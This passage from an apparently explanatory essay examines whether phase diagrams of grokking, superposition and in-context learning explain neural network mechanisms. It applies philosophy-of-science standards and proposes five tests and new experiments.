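*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) rejects the first-order account. It compares memorising to rapidly cooling a liquid into glass, a disordered state that is not the most stable one but changes extremely slowly. It compares generalising to the glass slowly relaxing towards a more stable state.

To support the analogy, Zhang and colleagues estimate entropy, a measure of how many weight settings have a given training loss and test accuracy. According to *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026), they find that generalising settings are accessible and statistically favoured, yet ordinary training stays among the rarer memorising ones for a long time. The paper objects that this analysis doesn't describe the dynamics directly and simply attributes the delay to weak gradients once the training loss is low.

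Both accounts therefore agree that generalising is favoured in the end, but they disagree about whether a barrier separates the memorising and generalising solutions. Bi and colleagues think a general slowdown doesn't naturally explain a common crossing and growing variation. However, their data can't confirm a barrier because they lack clear evidence of two coexisting minima.

### What determines the delay

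The competition between solutions explains which one is favoured and why this changes with dataset size, but not how long a network keeps memorising after generalising has become the better solution. Varma and colleagues show this with a simulation in which two lookup tables represent the circuits. The simulation groks when the efficient, generalising table learns slowly. If both tables learn at the same speed, test loss falls along with training loss, even though the best solution is unchanged.

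Lakkapragada borrowed the Arrhenius law for the speed of chemical reactions to hypothesise that the logarithm of the delay changes linearly with the difference in free energy between the memorising and generalising states. Of 500 networks trained on 40% of the pairs for $p=53$, 168 grokked. The fitted line sloped downwards, which Lakkapragada considers consistent with the hypothesis, but the free energy difference explained little of the variation. However, the printed formula implies an upward slope unless its temperature factor is negative. In the toy model of superposition, the direction of the slope depended on how Lakkapragada identified transitions, so that test was inconclusive.

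The weak result isn't surprising, because the speed of a chemical reaction depends on the barrier between the two states, not on the difference between them. Lakkapragada's next step is to estimate the corresponding barrier in grokking, but there may not be one if Zhang and colleagues are right that grokking is slow relaxation.

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) instead fitted a power law directly to the delay across 384 combinations of training settings. Doubling the amount of data cut the time to generalise by about three quarters, doubling weight decay by about a third, and doubling the learning rate by about 30%. Doubling the width had a much smaller effect. Weight decay can therefore change the delay considerably even where it doesn't change the critical dataset size. The fit explains 73% of the variation, but a power law can't hold close to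 the critical size, since it gives a finite delay for any amount of data.

Gning and Dohmatob derive the delay in their model from the equations of gradient descent. When the number of examples $n$ exceeds the number of noise features $d$, the noise weights settle quickly, while the contribution of the useful feature, which has strength $s$, grows on a time scale of about $1/\big(s(1-d/n)\big)$. Halving $s$ therefore roughly doubles the delay. With 360 noise features, increasing the data from 400 to 720 examples makes the growth about five times as fast. A smaller starting weight on the useful feature also lengthens the delay, which occurs even without weight decay.

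## Judging whether a phase diagram explains a mechanism

A phase diagram can help show where a solution appears, why it prevails over the alternatives there, and how it works inside, but these are separate questions. In grokking, Varma and colleagues found by experiment the critical dataset size at which the generalising solution takes over. Their comparison of weight norms is an account of why it does. Other researchers had already shown how it works by taking a trained network apart and finding the trigonometric method. Wurgaft and colleagues similarly divide research on in-context learning into studies of what strategies networks follow, when they use them, how they implement them and why they learn them.

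A derived phase boundary explains why a model learns one solution rather than another. It also explains how a solution works if the derivation specifies each candidate's weights or operations. The candidate $[1,-1]$ in the two-feature model is specified this fully, since those two weights and the biases are the whole network. By contrast, the memorising predictor in in-context learning is a formula for outputs. Many arrangements of attention and feedforward weights could compute it, and the derivation would be the same for all of them.

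### Standards from philosophy

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argues that an explanation has to show what would have happened under other conditions. A swept map shows this for the settings on its axes. But it can't show what networks without biases would do at the same settings. One can work that out from a formula for each candidate's loss.

In *Equilibrium explanation*, Sober (1983) considers explanations that don't depend on a particular history. His main example is Ronald Fisher's argument for why males and females are about equally common in many species. Suppose a population has 40 males and 60 females. Every child has one father and one mother, so the average male has 1.5 times as many children as the average female. Parents who produce more sons therefore have more grandchildren, and the ratio moves back towards equality. If there are more males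 than females, parents who produce more daughters have the advantage, and the ratio again moves towards equality. The explanation doesn't require knowing the population's original ratio, because all starting ratios lead to the same equilibrium.

Comparing losses explains a trained network in this way only if training reaches the best solution from most starting points. That is doubtful near a first-order boundary, where both solutions are local minima.

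Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, set a different standard. They argue that a model explains a phenomenon, instead of redescribing it, only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. One of their examples is itself a theory of a phase transition. When people move both index fingers from side to side in parallel and speed up, they suddenly switch to moving them in mirror image. The Haken–Kelso–Bunz model reproduces this with a score for the phase difference $\phi$ between the fingers:

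$$V(\phi)=-a\cos\phi-b\cos2\phi$$

Mirror movement is $\phi=0$ and parallel movement is $\phi=\pi$. Parallel movement is a local minimum as long as $b>a/4$, and the ratio $b/a$ falls as the fingers speed up. The equation reproduces the switch from parallel to mirror movement, but neither $a$ nor $b$ corresponds to a muscle or a group of neurons, so by Kaplan and Craver's standard the equation only describes the switch.

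People switch from parallel to mirror movement only when the minimum for parallel movement disappears, even though mirror movement has the lower score at every speed. Setting two scores equal would put the boundary in the wrong place for any system that behaves like this.

Some philosophers think Kaplan and Craver set too strict a requirement for explanation. In *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, Ross disputes their claim that all explanations in neuroscience are mechanistic. In *Moving Beyond Causes*, Rice (2013) argues that many optimality models explain through a highly idealised equilibrium without accurately representing the causes. Fisher, for instance, explained the sex ratio without evidence of genes for it. The dispute matters less for phase diagrams if we separate the question of why a solution wins from the question of how it works. A derivation that doesn't map onto the mechanism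 can answer the first question but not the second.

### Five tests

These standards suggest five tests for a derived boundary:

- **Independent rivals:** The researchers listed the rival solutions before the sweep, or derived them from the model's equations.
- **No fitting:** They calculated the boundary from quantities that they had not fitted to it.
- **New changes:** The derivation correctly predicts the effect of a new change, such as removing the biases or replacing the activation function.
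- **Matching weights:** The weights of networks in each region match the solution that the diagram names there.
- **Selection:** The process that selects solutions, whether training or posterior sampling, follows the quantity that the derivation minimises.

The test of new changes comes from Woodward, the test of weights from Kaplan and Craver, and the test of selection from Sober. The other two tests guard against fitting an explanation to results already known.

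| Boundary | Independent rivals | No fitting | New changes | Matching weights | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features in one dimension | Unclear. The list may have come after the sweep. | Yes. The losses follow from the input distribution. | Partly. The losses extend to three features, but the list is incomplete without biases. | Mostly. The lengths and overlaps fit, though the best weights differ somewhat from the named ones. | Partly. The layouts agree, but networks near a boundary can stay in the worse solution. |
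| Pentagon to hexagon | Yes. The polygons follow from the equations, though others may exist. | Mostly. The prediction leaves out some constants. | Yes. The theory also gives the right order of phases for four and five features. | Yes. Above 400 examples, most samples lie close to known polygons. | Yes for the posterior, no for training. SGD never made the switch. |
| Positional to semantic attention | Yes. Both solutions come out of the equations. | Yes. The calculation has no fitted numbers. | Partly. It works for different target mixtures, but tests of changed models had no predicted boundary. | Yes. Trained weights have the predicted overlaps. | No. Random starts can end in either minimum or in neither. |
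| In-context learning | Yes. Each predictor is the best one for a distribution that the experimenters chose. | No. Three numbers come from fitting the networks' outputs. | Partly. The switch took disproportionately longer with more tasks, as predicted, but the last two came late. | Untested. The comparison uses only outputs. | Doubtful. Slowing the learning of one solution moved a similar threshold. |
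| Critical dataset size | Partly. The generalising circuit is well understood, but "memorising" covers many circuits. | No. Only experiments can locate the boundary. | Yes. The theory predicted ungrokking before anyone had seen it. | Partly. The trigonometric part accounts for the generalising networks' output, but the memorising circuits are unknown. | Partly. Ungrokking fits, but networks also grok without weight decay. |

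None of these boundaries passes every test, and the consequences depend on which test it fails. If a boundary fails the selection test, as it does for attention, the derivation explains which solution is best but not what training produces. If researchers fitted numbers to the map, as in in-context learning, the boundary's position is weak evidence for the theory, although its shape may be good evidence. An earlier example from neuroscience shows that a formula can predict well without showing the mechanism. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley wrote equations that accurately reproduced the nerve impulse, but they insisted that the equations did not explain it, because the underlying mechanism was still unknown.

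### Stories invented afterwards

In *The Spandrels of San Marco* (1979), the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised colleagues who explained every trait of an organism as the best solution to some problem. When one explanation failed, these colleagues invented another, and they rarely considered that a trait might be a by-product with no function of its own. The same could happen with phase diagrams, because a researcher who is free to choose both the candidate solutions and the measure of complexity can make many different boundaries look optimal.

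Such a story is easier to check for a network than for an animal, because a biologist usually can't build the animal that natural selection eliminated, but anyone can set a network's weights to a rejected candidate and measure its loss. Some of the predictions also had a real chance of being wrong. If networks had kept the rule for modular addition after training on a tiny subset of the data with weight decay, that would have been strong evidence against Varma and colleagues' theory.

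The warning about by-products still applies. Every trained pentagon has a specific negative bias on its ignored feature, and comparing losses will never explain that value. Elhage and colleagues suspect the elegant shapes in their toy model are at least partly peculiar to it, which is another reason not to look for a purpose in every detail.

The best protection against choosing candidates to fit a known result is to publish them and the predicted boundary before running the sweep. A good test would use an activation function that nobody has tried, because changing the activation function is already known to alter the two-feature diagram considerably. One could derive the new diagram with all the weights and biases tuned, and only then train the networks. The result would show whether the original success depended on knowing the answer in advance.

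A comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper describes an informal prediction of this kind. Researchers had trained a transformer on the board game Othello and could recover the board from its activations only with a nonlinear method. This seemed to be evidence against the idea that networks represent features as directions. Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, suggested that the network might be using different features. Neel Nanda, who had independently reached the same conclusion, then found that the network represents a square's contents as "mine" or "my opponent's" instead of black or white, and that a linear method can recover this. The result is persuasive because the earlier evidence had suggested the opposite.

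### Several theories for one boundary

A derivation can match a boundary for the wrong reason. Wurgaft and colleagues point out that Carroll and colleagues reached a fairly similar formula for the odds between memorising and generalising from different assumptions. The penalty for complexity is constant in one formula and grows as $\log n$ in the other. Between 10,000 and 1,000,000 examples, $\log n$ grows by only half, so a fitted exponent could easily hide the difference. The phase diagram supports some trade-off between loss and complexity, but it doesn't show which kind of complexity matters.

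One could distinguish them by changing the architecture while keeping the tasks the same. Program length would stay the same, while $\lambda$ would generally change. But Wurgaft and colleagues fit a new exponent $\beta$ for each architecture, which could absorb the effect. They assume a simple relation between a solution's program length and its complexity for a transformer. They call this assumption a crucial limitation and suggest replacing it with a measure that depends on the architecture. A convincing test would be to predict the new boundary from such a measure without refitting anything.

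Another experiment could test both theories against the view that learning speed decides the outcome. Some networks would start in the memorising solution and others in the generalising one, and all would train on the same number of tasks near the threshold. Both groups should end with the same behaviour if the trade-off decides the outcome, but they should keep their starting solutions if learning speed decides it, because each network already has a solution. A barrier between the solutions could also stop networks from switching, so one would have to repeat the experiment with longer training and added noise.

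### Does weight norm select the solution in grokking?

The main dispute about the critical dataset size is whether weight norm selects the solution at all. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) lists counterexamples, including networks that grokked modular addition without weight decay while their weight norm rose.

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, trained one network to add modulo 113 until it grokked. They then used its output probabilities as extra targets for a second network learning to add modulo 107 from 20% of the possible pairs. Without the extra targets, the second network failed to generalise within 30,000 steps, with or without weight decay. With them, it generalised quickly even without weight decay, and its weight norm kept rising. Singh and colleagues conclude that neither weight decay nor a falling norm can be the main explanation of grokking.

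This is good evidence that networks can grok without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues already accept, but much weaker evidence about the boundary. For addition modulo 107, 20% of the pairs is 2,290 examples, more than some of Varma and colleagues' networks needed for a similar task. Singh and colleagues put the critical threshold at about 25% of the pairs, but their unaided networks may have had more data than the true critical size and just needed more time. Help from the first network also changes the competition, because a memorising network then has to reproduce that network's probabilities as well as the right answers.

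The rising norm is not decisive either. Varma and colleagues' theory concerns the norm a circuit needs to produce a given score, so a network could switch to a more efficient circuit and still end up with larger weights if it also raised its scores. Settling this would require comparing norms at equal scores before and after grokking.

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports a close link between the weight norm and when networks grok. With weight decay of 3, networks grokked at a norm of about 49 across a tenfold range of learning rates, although the time they took varied sevenfold. With weight decay of 1 and 0.3, they grokked at norms of about 55 and 63. The norm at grokking also rose with task size, from 42 for $p=29$ to 67 for $p=97$. The paper treats this link as an observation and tests the norm's causal role separately.

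This norm changes with weight decay, so it can't be a fixed threshold between the two solutions. It is evidence about when a network switches between them, but not about which one the network should end in.

A better test of the theory would penalize weights in some layers more heavily than weights in others. Researchers could measure the new penalty on each circuit, using networks that contain only that circuit, and calculate the dataset size at which the two penalties are equal. If ungrokking moved to that size, it would be strong evidence that the penalty determines which solution the network learns. The theory would also have a boundary predicted in advance, which it currently lacks. Because results vary widely between random seeds, the new penalty would have to move the boundary by a lot for the shift to be detectable.

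### When history decides

A derivation can correctly identify the best solution and still explain little about trained networks if the starting weights determine where training ends. Attention is the clearest case in the table. However, the ranking of solutions and the starting weights can also affect different aspects of the result. Varma and colleagues suspect that many circuits implement the trigonometric method, using different sets of frequencies, and that the random starting weights determine which one training finds. The size of the dataset could still determine whether the network keeps any of these circuits.

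One can measure the influence of history by slowly changing a condition during training, first in one direction and then in the other. The loss for rare features gives definite predictions for two features in one dimension. Suppose both features have density $p$ and the network starts out ignoring the less important one. As that feature's importance $I$ rises, the network should keep ignoring it past the tie at $I\approx0.427p$. At $I=0.5p$, the feature's weight should jump to about $-0.75$, given a little noise to move it off zero. If $I$ then falls, the weight should shrink gradually to about $-0.45$ and return to zero only at $I\approx0.415p$.

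If trained networks follow this loop, history matters only between $0.415p$ and $0.5p$, and the comparison of losses explains the result everywhere else. If the loop is much wider, something else is keeping networks from switching solutions. A narrower loop would suggest that training noise carries them over the barrier.

For the pentagon and the hexagon, one could add noise to SGD in two ways. Noise in only the ignored feature's weights and bias would let that feature's output switch on again, while noise in every direction could also carry the network out of the 5⁺-gon. If the hexagon appears only with noise in every direction, the main obstacle is the barrier around the 5⁺-gon. If it appears with either kind, the main obstacle was the missing gradient. If it never appears, even in very long runs, we still don't know why training doesn't reach the solution with the higher posterior probability.

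For attention, the natural experiment is to train from many random starts on both sides of the predicted boundary. In 1,000 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and the hidden semantic direction is typically only about 0.03, so these starts contain almost no information about the answer. If the share of runs that end in the semantic solution rises sharply at the boundary, the difference in loss determines which solution training reaches. If the share depends mostly on the small initial overlap and hardly changes at the boundary, the starting point determines the outcome. Cui and colleagues' theory does not cover the dynamics from random starts, and they say it is unclear whether any training method would reliably find the lower minimum.

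### From toy models to real networks

Even a complete explanation of a toy model may not apply to a large network. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition itself to carry over, but are much less sure about the geometry and the way it develops during training.

Evolutionary biologists have the same problem. Sober notes in *What Is Evolutionary Theory?* that their models predict what will happen if certain conditions hold, but not how often those conditions hold in nature. Fisher's argument, for example, assumes random mating. William Hamilton later applied the same reasoning to cases where brothers compete with one another for mates, and found that mothers should produce mostly daughters rather than the equal sex ratio Fisher derived. Biologists have observed this in many parasitic wasps.

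For neural networks, too, the reasoning may transfer even if the boundary doesn't. Varma and colleagues explain that the sharp change in grokking requires two separate groups of circuits with nothing in between. A language model combines many skills, such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and its circuits probably learn at different speeds. No single circuit fits the training data perfectly, so it is unclear how to compare their efficiency. The same preference for efficient circuits might then produce many small changes instead of one sharp transition.

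The superposition diagram is hard to test directly because nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model. Researchers could get around this by inventing people and adding texts about them to the training data at controlled rates. They could then train several copies of the model and measure how much the direction for each invented person overlaps with other directions. If the overlap rises or falls with frequency as predicted, the trade-off between storing a feature and avoiding interference probably applies. An abrupt change at a frequency calculated in advance would be much stronger evidence, because it would mean that the boundary itself also applies to the language model.
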